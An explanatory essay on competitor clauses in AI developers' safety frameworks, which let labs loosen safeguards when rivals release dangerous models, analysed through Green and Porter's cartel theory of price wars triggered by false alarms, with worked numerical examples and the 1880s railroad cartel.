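# Imperfect monitoring of rival AI releases, and how false alarms can loosen safeguards at every lab

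## What do AI developers say they will do if a rival releases a dangerous model?

A competitor clause is a provision in an AI developer's safety policy that makes its safety requirements depend on what rival developers do. OpenAI, for example, has reserved the right to lower the safeguards on its models if another company releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Companies see only part of one another's models, tests and protections, and often see them late. A company may therefore react to a breach that never happened, and its rivals may then react to what it did. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter described a similar problem in price-fixing, showing how a price war can start among firms that have all kept their agreement. Whether AI developers could end up loosening their safeguards in the same way depends first on what they have written in their safety policies.

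### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on when a model is dangerous and what the developer must then do. Thirteen organisations had one by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London. The frameworks began as voluntary documents. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they later served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

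A framework relies mainly on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if, compared with the tools of 2021, it gives meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified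 what those safeguards would be. The framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Safeguards are the measures that keep a dangerous ability from causing harm. Some change the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse harmful requests even when users try to trick it (a "jailbreak"). Others work outside the model. Staff and software watch for misuse, the company limits certain functions to trusted users, and security controls protect the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. OpenAI also plans for safeguards against a model that causes severe harm on its own, without a malicious user.

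### Why a developer would tie its duties to its rivals

In 2023, Anthropic committed, largely without reference to other developers, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The argument for taking rivals into account is that the danger to the public comes from all developers' models together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer pauses to build protections while others continue without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

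Safeguards also take money and time, so a company that builds them while its competitors do not may fall behind. As Williams and colleagues observe, no company says this openly in its framework, though it would be strange if none had thought of it. The cost may be smaller than it looks, since a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, emphasises this benefit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He has a stake in this claim and gives no figures for it, and in the same passage he grants that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real".

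Developers turn these motives into a rule using marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. That risk depends on the baseline chosen, which might be what people can do without AI, the state of the world in some past year, or the developer's own previous release. A competitor clause uses rivals' models as the baseline instead.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of that choice. Suppose that removing the safeguards from lab A's model would create a 3 in 1,000 chance each year of a successful biological attack if no other lab offered such a model. If lab B has already released an equally capable model with no safeguards, attackers can use B's model instead. The absolute risk is then 3 in 1,000 whatever A does, and the marginal risk of A removing its safeguards is roughly zero. But if A has misread B's release and B's safeguards in fact work, removing A's safeguards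 adds the full 3 in 1,000. With a 10 per cent chance of such a misreading, the expected added risk is 0.3 in 1,000, which is no longer roughly zero.

Even if a developer judges B's model correctly, the marginal risk argument for loosening safeguards also requires that attackers know B's model is the unprotected one, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold. The argument hardly works for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, and a second careless company adds its users to those of the first. Other industries do use marginal risk, but they rarely take a competitor's failings as the baseline. According to the same brief, it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a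 regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, had no competitor clause. OpenAI added one in version 2, dated 15 April 2025, as section 4.3, "Marginal risk". The section covers the possibility that another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI says it could adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability if it is "able to rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred".

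This is a fairly narrow permission. OpenAI may loosen its requirements but never has to. The scenario must already have happened, so a forecast that a rival is about to release something dangerous is not enough. The adjustment must also stay within the area concerned, so a rival's unprotected cyber model would not justify relaxing safeguards on biology. OpenAI does not define the rigorous confirmation it requires or say who would do the confirming. For ordinary launches, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee has oversight. Using the competitor clause to change OpenAI's own requirements would presumably follow the same process.

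OpenAI has attached further conditions beyond confirmation. OpenAI itself must assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This is the marginal-risk calculation from the example above, with the same difficulties, and OpenAI does not define "meaningfully" with a number.

OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment. If the company keeps its word, rivals and governments will learn of it. They may not learn much more, since OpenAI has set no deadline for the announcement and has not promised to name the rival.

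The remaining conditions are meant, in OpenAI's words, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The company must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and it must share information to validate this claim. The first condition sets a minimum, which Anthropic's clause of the time did not, but that minimum falls if the rival's protection is weaker. Suppose OpenAI's protection is 8 on a scale of ten and the rival's is 2. OpenAI could then drop to any level above 2 and still meet this condition, and only the judgement about overall risk would prevent a large reduction. If OpenAI has rated the rival at 2 when it is really at 7, the minimum is also too low. The information OpenAI must share only has to show that it remains more protective than the other developer. On the natural reading, it need not publish its evidence that the other developer crossed the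 line in the first place, and a false alarm, a signal of a breach when no breach took place, would be an error in that evidence.

Section 4.2 describes a second, less visible way that a rival's release could affect OpenAI's safeguards. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for a launch are sufficient, it considers the model's capability, the associated risks, the safeguards themselves, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline, it reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with "any public evidence of the safeguards applied for those models". The conditions in section 4.3 do not apply here, so OpenAI does not have to confirm anything rigorously, announce anything, or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI does not say how much the baseline should weigh, or in which direction. But it says in section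 4.3 that a higher baseline limits what its own safeguards can achieve, which suggests that a careless rival would make weaker safeguards easier to accept. If so, a competitor's release could lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards for a launch without invoking section 4.3, based only on what the competitor had published.

As of December 2026, this still appears to be OpenAI's position. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European legal requirements. It wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI did not specify a version, so there is a small chance that the April 2025 wording is no longer current.

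### Anthropic: from an emergency exception to Appendix A

Anthropic has rewritten its clause more thoroughly than any other company. Its September 2023 policy contained only a narrow exception to the duty to pause, for an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" building up its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, in circumstances where AI itself would help with the defence. Anthropic might then loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with governmental authorities. A competitor with merely sloppy protections would not have qualified. Karnofsky (2026), giving his own views and not Anthropic's in *responsible scaling policy v3*, recalls that the policy also always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

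In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced a clause for emergencies with one that applied in conditions closer to ordinary competition. The new clause covered any other actor that "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures, and thereby pose a serious risk for the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in response, because the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. In return, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. This promise of advocacy replaced consultation with governments before acting. The clause was looser than OpenAI's because Anthropic could act on a forecast and did not have to remain more protective than the rival. It remained in version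 2.2, of May 2025, and stood until February 2026.

Then came a full rewrite. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company gave a collective action problem as its reason and separated two things that it had previously run together: plans that it expects to carry out whatever others do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. What still ties Anthropic to the recommendations is Appendix A, a short list of "competitor-contingent commitments". The newest version of the policy is 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, and its Appendix A has these scenarios:

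| Scenario | What Anthropic has to know | What it then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
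| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has "strong evidence" that all competitors who have, or will soon have, a highly capable frontier model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Meet or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as its best efforts can assess it, and delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | It has "strong evidence" that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could introduce at comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

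"Highly capable" refers to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its normal pace for reasons plausibly related to automation. Anthropic adjusted this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true, and together they bring Anthropic close to the situation for which it wrote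 the first two rows of the table, but those rows also require knowledge about competitors.

The rewrite also reversed the clause's logic. Until February 2026, strict safeguards were Anthropic's default, and bad news about a rival could switch them off. Under Appendix A, the strictest duties apply only once Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals. Suppose Anthropic and a competitor both have highly capable models, and Anthropic cannot tell how well the competitor has protected its model. Under the old clause, this doubt was a reason to keep the safeguards. Under the new one, the duty to match careful competitors applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them, so doubt about a single company keeps the duty from starting. Anthropic's duty as leader begins only with clear evidence of its lead, but ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing in the lead, which a mistaken report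 of a rival's progress could bring about.

Anthropic's policy limits what the company may do even when it is unsure about its competitors. The company says it will maintain or improve its present protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. If it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk while absolute risk across the industry is high, it must set out what it knows of its competitors' capabilities and protections and how the comparison affected its reasoning. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the risk report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that also approves the company's outside reviewers, must explicitly approve it too. Since April the policy has also included a reminder that the company may pause in any circumstances it thinks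 appropriate. Anthropic (2026) describes this addition as a clarification.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) gives the length as six weeks, with a possible extension if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei calls Anthropic's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral". The text of a clause is therefore a poor guide to everything a company will do, but rivals and the public can hold the company to it.

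### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

For a few months in 2025, Google DeepMind had the most open-ended wording. Its first framework, of May 2024, made no comparison with competitors. In the second version, of February 2025, the company wrote that its own use of the protocols "may depend on whether" other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. The wording set no threshold for rivals to cross and no standard of evidence. Google DeepMind removed the line in September 2025 but kept some of the idea. Under the September text, the company may still adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The company also still maintains that certain protections lose much of their social value unless the whole field applies them.

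Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025, and as of October 2025 they had no separate clause about rivals. Rivals' models may instead matter earlier, when each company decides whether its own model is dangerous. A Meta model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Taken literally, this means Meta's model would no longer be critical if a rival released an equally able one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model gives material "uplift" beyond publicly available research and existing tools. It gives internet search as an example, but other companies' models might also count.

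This design, which builds the baseline into the threshold, is less conspicuous than OpenAI's and possibly weaker. A rival's release can change what a company's policy requires without the company lowering any safeguard it had promised, so the company doesn't have to announce that it is invoking an exception. Regulators have only begun to address the question. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies compare with open models when setting security measures, but it is less clear whether they can do so for other safety measures.

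### What each company has to know

All of these provisions depend on facts about other developers. OpenAI has to establish that another company's system has reached High or Critical and lacks comparable safeguards. Anthropic has to judge which competitors will soon have a highly capable model and how well they would contain it. Meta has to know whether an attacker could have done the same with another company's model.

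Companies find it hard to tell whether even their own models have crossed a risk threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that its own progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2, which is its threshold. The evaluation nonprofit METR, working from the unredacted report and other private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures.

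No company has that kind of access to a rival. A competitor's published test results may be incomplete or hard to compare, and outsiders cannot see some of its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges at the start of Appendix A that in many cases "we will not have enough information to determine that the relevant scenario ...", and that it will have to use its best judgement. Its competitors are in the same position when they assess Anthropic. It is unclear what happens when several companies have such clauses, each acts on imperfect information about the others, and one misjudges a rival.

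## Why can a price war break out among firms that all kept their agreement?

Economists studied this kind of misjudgement in price-fixing long before AI developers wrote safety frameworks. A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to keep prices high. Every member profits from the agreement, but none can go to court if another breaks it, and each sees only part of what the others do. The theory starts with how such an agreement can hold without outside enforcement.

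### The temptation to cheat

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no production costs. The price is $100 minus the total number of units they sell. Their joint profit is highest if they sell 50 units in total, at $50. If each sells 25 as agreed, each earns $1,250. If one secretly sells 37.5 instead, the price falls to $37.50, and the cheating firm earns about $1,406 while the firm that kept the agreement earns about $938.

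If both firms abandon the agreement and each chooses its most profitable quantity given what the other sells, each sells 33.3 units at a price of $33.33 and earns a profit of $1,111. Economists call this outcome the Cournot equilibrium. It is an example of a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Both firms would prefer the agreement, but if they meet only once, it can't hold because each gains by breaking it.

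Firms usually compete with the same rivals again, so a firm that cheats on an agreement can lose future profits. Game theorists model this as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice every period. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next period is worth relative to the same payoff today. With δ = 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today, and an income of $1 every period, starting today and continuing forever, is worth $1 + $0.90 + $0.81 + …, or $10.

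*Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) gives a simple example. Each of two players earns 1 per period if both cooperate and 0 if neither does, and a player who cheats a cooperating partner earns 2. Suppose both follow a trigger strategy, a rule to cooperate until a bad signal appears and then stop cooperating for a set time or for good. In this example, the bad signal is any cheating, and the players stop for good. A player who cheats earns 2 once and nothing afterwards. If neither cheats, each earns 1 in every period, which is worth 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as cheating whenever δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 10 and cheating is worth 2.

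In this example, each player sees exactly what the other did. Both can work out that cheating does not pay, so neither cheats and the punishment never happens. This makes the threat hard for economists to study in real industries, because a threat that is never carried out does not show up in the data. The example also fails to explain price wars, in which firms do carry out the threat.

### Stigler and the secret price cut

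George Stigler thought secrecy was the main difficulty for cartels. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), he argued that any member who can secretly break a price agreement will earn more than by keeping it, so every cartel has to find out who is cheating. He expected a firm that had cut its price to deny it or blame a disobedient subordinate. Or it might leave its official price alone and give the customer better terms in some other way. Buyers would make cheating harder to detect by inventing low offers from one seller to get a discount from another.

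Price cuts are easier to catch when more customers receive them. If a rival has only a 1 per cent chance of hearing about any single discount, a firm that gives the discount to 100 customers still has a 63 per cent chance of discovery, and with 1,000 customers discovery is nearly certain. Stigler concluded that cartels would hold up better when selling to many small buyers than to a few large ones. They would also do well when selling to governments, which often open sealed bids in public and so reveal what every seller offered.

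In most other cases a firm has to infer cheating from its own sales. It loses some customers every year for ordinary reasons, so it has to judge when its losses are too large to be bad luck. Dennis Carlton and Sam Peltzman compare this to a game of dice in their *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010). Suppose a player who should lose about 15 rounds in 50 with a fair die loses 20. A fair die would produce at least 20 losses about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence of cheating. If the same player loses 400 rounds in 1,000, the die is almost certainly loaded.

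Under Stigler's rule, a firm suspects a rival if the firm loses more customers than usual and the rival gains more of them than usual, each by at least one standard deviation (a common measure of normal variation). He estimates that both happen together by chance about 10 per cent of the time, so a firm that follows the rule will raise many false alarms. It will also miss a good deal of cheating. With five sellers, 20 buyers, and 95 per cent of buyers staying with their usual supplier, a price-cutter can take sales from each rival worth up to 11.4 per cent of a firm's average sales before that rival becomes suspicious. With 400 buyers, the figure is 1.9 per cent.

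Stigler wrote mostly about detection. He expected price cuts to disappear once rivals detected and matched them. He did not explain why firms should carry out a costly punishment on evidence that is often wrong.

### Green and Porter's price wars

Green and Porter (1984) studied this question in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. In their model, several firms sell an identical product, and each firm privately decides how much to produce in each period. The market price depends on the firms' total output and on demand, which varies randomly. The firms can see the price, but not one another's output or the state of demand.

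In the example with two firms, suppose the price is $37.50 when it should be $50. One firm may have raised its output to 37.5 units. Or both may have sold their 25 units as agreed, in a period when demand was a quarter lower than normal. The price is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which one happened.

Green and Porter's firms deal with this by agreeing on a trigger price. They restrict their output as long as the market price stays above it. When the price falls below it, they all switch to their Cournot outputs for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement. The period without cooperation that follows a bad signal is called the punishment phase, and in a cartel it is a price war. A firm considering producing more than its share has to weigh a sure gain now against a higher chance of a price war that would hurt it too. In equilibrium the two exactly balance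 at the agreed output, so no firm wants to produce more.

Eventually, though, weak demand alone will push the price below the trigger, and the industry will go through a price war that no firm caused. The standard view at the time was that repeated price wars meant firms kept trying and failing to form a cartel, so the authorities had little reason to step in. Green and Porter concluded that a cartel working as well as it could could also produce this pattern. Economists have since looked for the pattern in the records of real cartels, starting with the American railroads of the 1880s.

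The model applies only to certain industries. Conditions have to be stable enough for firms to form accurate expectations of one another. Output has to be the only thing firms can choose, so that they cannot divide up the market or punish one suspect without hurting the rest. All information except each firm's own output has to be public, and the firms have to watch the same signal to tell whether they are in a price war. Finally, that signal has to be imperfect. If every contract went to the winner of a publicly announced auction, cheating would be obvious and price wars would never start.

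### The model with numbers

A simplified version keeps this logic but leaves out output and demand. Profits are scaled so that a firm earns 1 per period while everyone cooperates and 0 during a price war. A firm that cheats earns an extra g in that period. At the end of each cooperative period, all firms see either a good or a bad signal. The bad signal has probability p if everyone complied and a higher probability q if one firm cheated. After a bad signal, the firms fight a price war for T periods and then resume cooperating.

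Let V be the value of the agreement to a firm at the start of a cooperative period, counting all future profits at their discounted worth. The firm earns 1 now. With probability 1 − p the signal is good, and the next period is worth V again. With probability p the signal is bad, the firm earns nothing for T periods, and V comes only afterwards, which reduces it by a factor of δ^T. So

V = 1 + δ(1 − p)V + δpδ^T V

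and solving for V gives

V = 1/(1 − δ + pδ(1 − δ^T)).

Without false alarms, p is 0 and V is 1/(1 − δ), the value of uninterrupted cooperation. The last term in the denominator is the loss from false alarms, which grows with their frequency and with the length of the price war.

Now suppose that one firm cheats for a single period. It gains g, and the probability of a price war rises from p to q. A price war costs the firm the difference between V and δ^T V, starting next period, which today is worth δ(1 − δ^T)V. The firm will keep the agreement if the extra risk costs it at least as much as it gains:

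(q − p)δ(1 − δ^T)V ≥ g.

Suppose δ = 0.9, g = 0.5 and q = 0.5, so that cheating sets off the alarm half the time, and false alarms occur in 10 per cent of cooperative periods. A one-period price war is too short to deter cheating, because the left side of the condition is 0.33, less than the 0.5 gained by cheating. With two periods it is 0.58, which is enough, and V is about 8.5, compared with 10 if the firms could observe each other perfectly.

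A firm can gain 0.5 by cheating, so the threat of a price war must add more than that to a cheater's expected losses. At p = 0.25 the price war has to last six periods, since five would add only 0.48 and six add 0.51. V falls to about 4.9, less than half the value of perfect cooperation. At p = 0.30 no price war is long enough, because even ending the agreement for good after the first bad signal would add only 0.49. The agreement can hold only up to a false-alarm rate of about 29.6 per cent.

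| Chance of a false alarm per cooperative period (p) | Shortest price war that deters cheating (T) | Value of the agreement (V) | Share of time spent in price wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 periods, never used | 10 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 2 periods | 8.5 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 4 periods | 6.2 | 44% |
| 0.25 | 6 periods | 4.9 | 60% |
| 0.30 | none | no agreement | always |

V falls so quickly because false alarms both start more price wars and force the firms to make each war longer. When honest firms produce bad signals nearly as often as cheats do, cheating adds little to a firm's risk of punishment, so only a very severe punishment will deter cheating. Making the war longer than necessary wastes money. At p = 0.10, ending cooperation for good would also work as a deterrent, but V would be 5.3 instead of 8.5.

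The results also depend on how tempting cheating is. In the example with two firms, cheating brings an extra $156 and cooperation is worth $139 more than a price war, so g, the ratio of the two, is about 1.1. At that value, and still with 10 per cent false alarms, the price war has to last six periods.

Bagwell and Wolinsky (2002) analyse a similar model in *Game Theory and Industrial Organization*. Two firms set prices, and in some periods no customers come. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether its rival undercut it or the market was empty. A firm that cheats doubles its profit, but its rival always sells nothing, so cheating always produces the bad signal. With δ = 0.9, the agreement can survive if the market is empty no more than 44 per cent of the time. The firms can tolerate more false alarms than in the earlier example, even though the temptation to cheat is twice as large,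 because no cheating goes unnoticed.

### Why firms must punish although nobody cheated

In equilibrium, the firms in Green and Porter's model never cheat. Each can work out that complying is the others' best choice, so it infers from a low price only that demand was weak. Every price war therefore starts from a false alarm, and the firms fight it even though they know the alarm is false.

Green and Porter ask why the firms don't just ignore the price. After a bad signal, a director could correctly point out that everybody kept the agreement and propose to carry on as before. But the same argument would apply after every later bad signal, so a firm that accepts it once should accept it every time. Bad signals would then have no consequences, any firm could cheat profitably without being punished, and the agreement would collapse through actual cheating.

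No single firm gains by refusing to take part either. In the price war, each firm produces its Cournot output, which is its best reply to the others' outputs. In the two-firm example, a firm that kept selling only 25 units while its rival sold 33.3 would earn about $1,042, less than the $1,111 it would earn by joining in.

This argument is weak because it considers only what one firm can do alone, and all the firms would gain by jointly calling off the price war. With p = 0.10, the agreement is worth 8.5 to each firm in normal times and about 6.9 at the start of a two-period war, so each would gain about 1.6 if they agreed by phone to ignore the bad signal. Nothing in the model prevents that call except that the firms do not expect to make it. If they expected it, the threat of a price war would no longer deter cheating. The agreement therefore works only if its members will carry out a punishment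 that they all know is undeserved and would all like to cancel.

The firms' certainty that nobody cheated also rests on strong assumptions. Green and Porter suppose that each firm has an accurate idea of its competitors' costs and expects them to act in their own interest. Real managers rarely know that much and may mistakenly believe that a rival cheated. But a price war can break out without this mistake, and correcting it would not remove the need for the price war.

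### The best possible punishment

A cartel might do better with a different punishment from the simple one Green and Porter studied, but the condition for deterring cheating limits how much better. If L is the present value of the loss that follows a bad signal, then (q − p)L must be at least g, so L must be at least g/(q − p). Honest firms suffer this loss with probability p in every period, so on average they can keep at most 1 − pg/(q − p) per period. Wolitzky (2024) derives the same limit in the MIT lecture notes *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, for all arrangements in which the players always act alike.

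In the example this gives a maximum V of 8.75 at p = 0.10 and 5.0 at p = 0.25. The simple price wars come close, with 8.5 and 4.9, but fall slightly short because they must last a whole number of periods, which makes them a little harsher than necessary. At p = 0.10, the firms could reach the maximum by holding a public lottery after each bad signal, with an 84 per cent chance of starting a two-period war. A lottery with a 16 per cent chance of ending their cooperation for good would do just as well.

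This limit does not depend on the discount factor. Patient firms can cooperate in conditions where impatient ones can't, but they lose the same share of their profits to false alarms. With δ = 0.99, cooperation is possible even at p = 0.30, but the firms keep only a quarter of what perfect cooperation would earn them. Only a better signal or a smaller temptation to cheat reduces the loss.

In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) worked out the best symmetric arrangement for Green and Porter's model. The firms need only two levels of output and two sets of prices that determine when to switch between them. After each price, the firms continue with either the best or the worst equilibrium available to them, never one in between. In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990)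 found solutions of this kind in a much wider class of games.

Punishing severely on strong evidence of cheating can work better than punishing mildly on weak evidence. David Pearce gave the reason in a 1992 survey, excerpted in the blog post *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005): if firms react to a wider range of prices with a milder punishment, they distinguish less well between honest firms and cheats. Suppose in the example with two firms that demand varies around its normal level with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. With a trigger price of $37.50, honest firms set off a price war about 11 per cent of the time, and a firm that cheats by selling 37.5 units sets one off 50 per cent of the time. With a trigger of $30, the figures are 2 and 16 per cent. The punishment then has to be almost three times as severe, because a cheat is less likely to suffer it, but honest firms suffer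 it so much less often that their average loss falls by more than a third. How far a cartel can lower the trigger depends on how severe a punishment its members can credibly threaten. Robert Porter, who helped develop the original model, found that permanent punishment is often the best choice.

Firms that compete on output can threaten something worse than the Cournot equilibrium. They can flood the market for a while, selling even more than in ordinary competition. Each firm would prefer to sell less during this phase, but it takes part because the firms resume cooperating only once the price has fallen far enough to confirm that everyone joined in. Bagwell and Wolinsky remark that this story is less natural than Green and Porter's, although from outside it would still look like a cartel interrupted by price wars.

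Firms can also lose less profit to false alarms by agreeing to produce slightly more than the monopoly output in normal times. At the monopoly output, the temptation to cheat is large, so price wars must be long or frequent. Producing slightly more reduces the temptation and sacrifices very little profit, because profit barely changes near its maximum. The best agreement for Green and Porter's firms therefore sets output above the monopoly level even when no price war is on.

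All these arrangements are wasteful because every firm suffers after a bad signal. Firms could avoid this waste if they had separate evidence about each member and could pay each other. Wolitzky's notes describe such a scheme. With the numbers used here, each firm has its own signal, which is bad 10 per cent of the time if the firm complied and 50 per cent if it cheated, and a firm with a bad signal pays the other 1.25. Cheating makes a payment 40 percentage points more likely, which raises the expected payment by 0.5, the same amount the cheat would gain. Honest firms receive as much as they pay on average, so V returns to 10. The firms need the threat of a price war only against a member who refuses to pay. This scheme is impossible in Green and Porter's industry, because a low market price is equally strong evidence against every firm, so a payment that punished one firm would reward another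 that was just as likely to have cheated.

### When each firm has its own evidence

The firms in Green and Porter's model can start and end a price war together because they all see the same market price, which is an imperfect signal of what the other firms did. Game theorists call this arrangement public monitoring. Stigler's firms are an example of private monitoring, because each watches its own sales, an imperfect signal that the others do not see.

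Private monitoring makes cooperation much harder because firms in a working agreement know that their rivals have no reason to cheat. Suppose that one of these firms loses an unusual number of customers. It puts the loss down to chance. If the signal were public, the firm would still cut its prices, because it would know that its rivals had seen the signal too and were about to cut theirs. When the signal is private, its rivals may have noticed nothing. If it cuts its prices, it will be attacking firms that are still cooperating, and they may well take this for cheating, so it does better to do nothing. But if every firm reasons like this, a firm that does cheat has no punishment to fear.

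Wolitzky states this as a theorem in a second set of lecture notes, *Topics in Repeated Games* (2024), for a game with two players and two periods. In the first period each player can cooperate or cheat, and in the second they can coordinate on a good outcome or a bad one. If the players' signals are independent of each other, and each player's plan has to be strictly better than any alternative, then both cheat in the first period. This holds however accurate the signals are, unless they are perfect. If the players' signals are almost always the same, however, cooperation can survive, because a player who sees a bad signal can be fairly sure that the other saw it too.

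Theorists have found ways around the problem, most of them somewhat artificial. If a firm sometimes cheats at random, a bad signal becomes evidence of cheating again and gives its rival a reason to react. In other solutions, each firm adjusts its behaviour so that its rival is always indifferent between cooperating and cheating, which means the rival's beliefs about the firm's signals don't matter. Wolitzky notes that it is debatable whether people would behave this way, because a slight preference for one option could determine their choice instead of the signal. The most practical solution is for the firms to announce publicly what they have seen. The announcements can then serve the same purpose as the common market price, and much of the theory of public monitoring applies again, provided that each firm has a reason to report honestly.

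## Do real cartels and laboratory players behave as the model says?

Economists have studied a few cartels that left unusually good records to find out whether real price wars start from false alarms or from cheating. They have also studied the question in laboratories, where they can control how much the players see.

### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

The Joint Executive Committee was a legal cartel of American railroads that controlled rail traffic between Chicago and the East Coast. According to Ellison's lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*, it began with three members and hired Albert Fink, the leading cartel consultant of the day, who collected detailed figures on each railroad's shipments out of Chicago. A railroad knew its own price but not the prices its partners really charged, so if its share of the traffic fell, it could not easily tell whether a partner had cheated or demand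 had dropped.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railroads switched between cooperating and competing. He rejected the alternative that changes in costs and demand explained all the movements in price. He estimated that prices were about 66 per cent higher in cooperative periods than in price wars and that the railroads carried about a third less grain, which left their revenue about 11 per cent higher. The cartel was out of price wars for 75 per cent of its eight years, according to a 1979 dissertation by T. S. Ulen that Levenstein (1996) cites in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion*.

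Porter's test shows that price wars occurred, but not what started them. A cartel that truly broke down and then made a new agreement would leave almost the same record of prices and quantities. Earlier economists had read these price wars as evidence that the cartel could not survive without government help, and Fink himself called the arrangement a "house of cards". Nobody cheats in Green and Porter's model, but Levenstein notes that the railroads kept facing either cheating by members or demands from new entrants.

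Ellison (1994) re-examined the same cartel in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*. He estimated several models of what set off the price wars and how prices moved over the business cycle, allowing for secret price cuts by some railroads. His estimates gave some support to Green and Porter's theory. The evidence is modest because it comes from a single cartel, whose behavior economists have also explained in several other ways.

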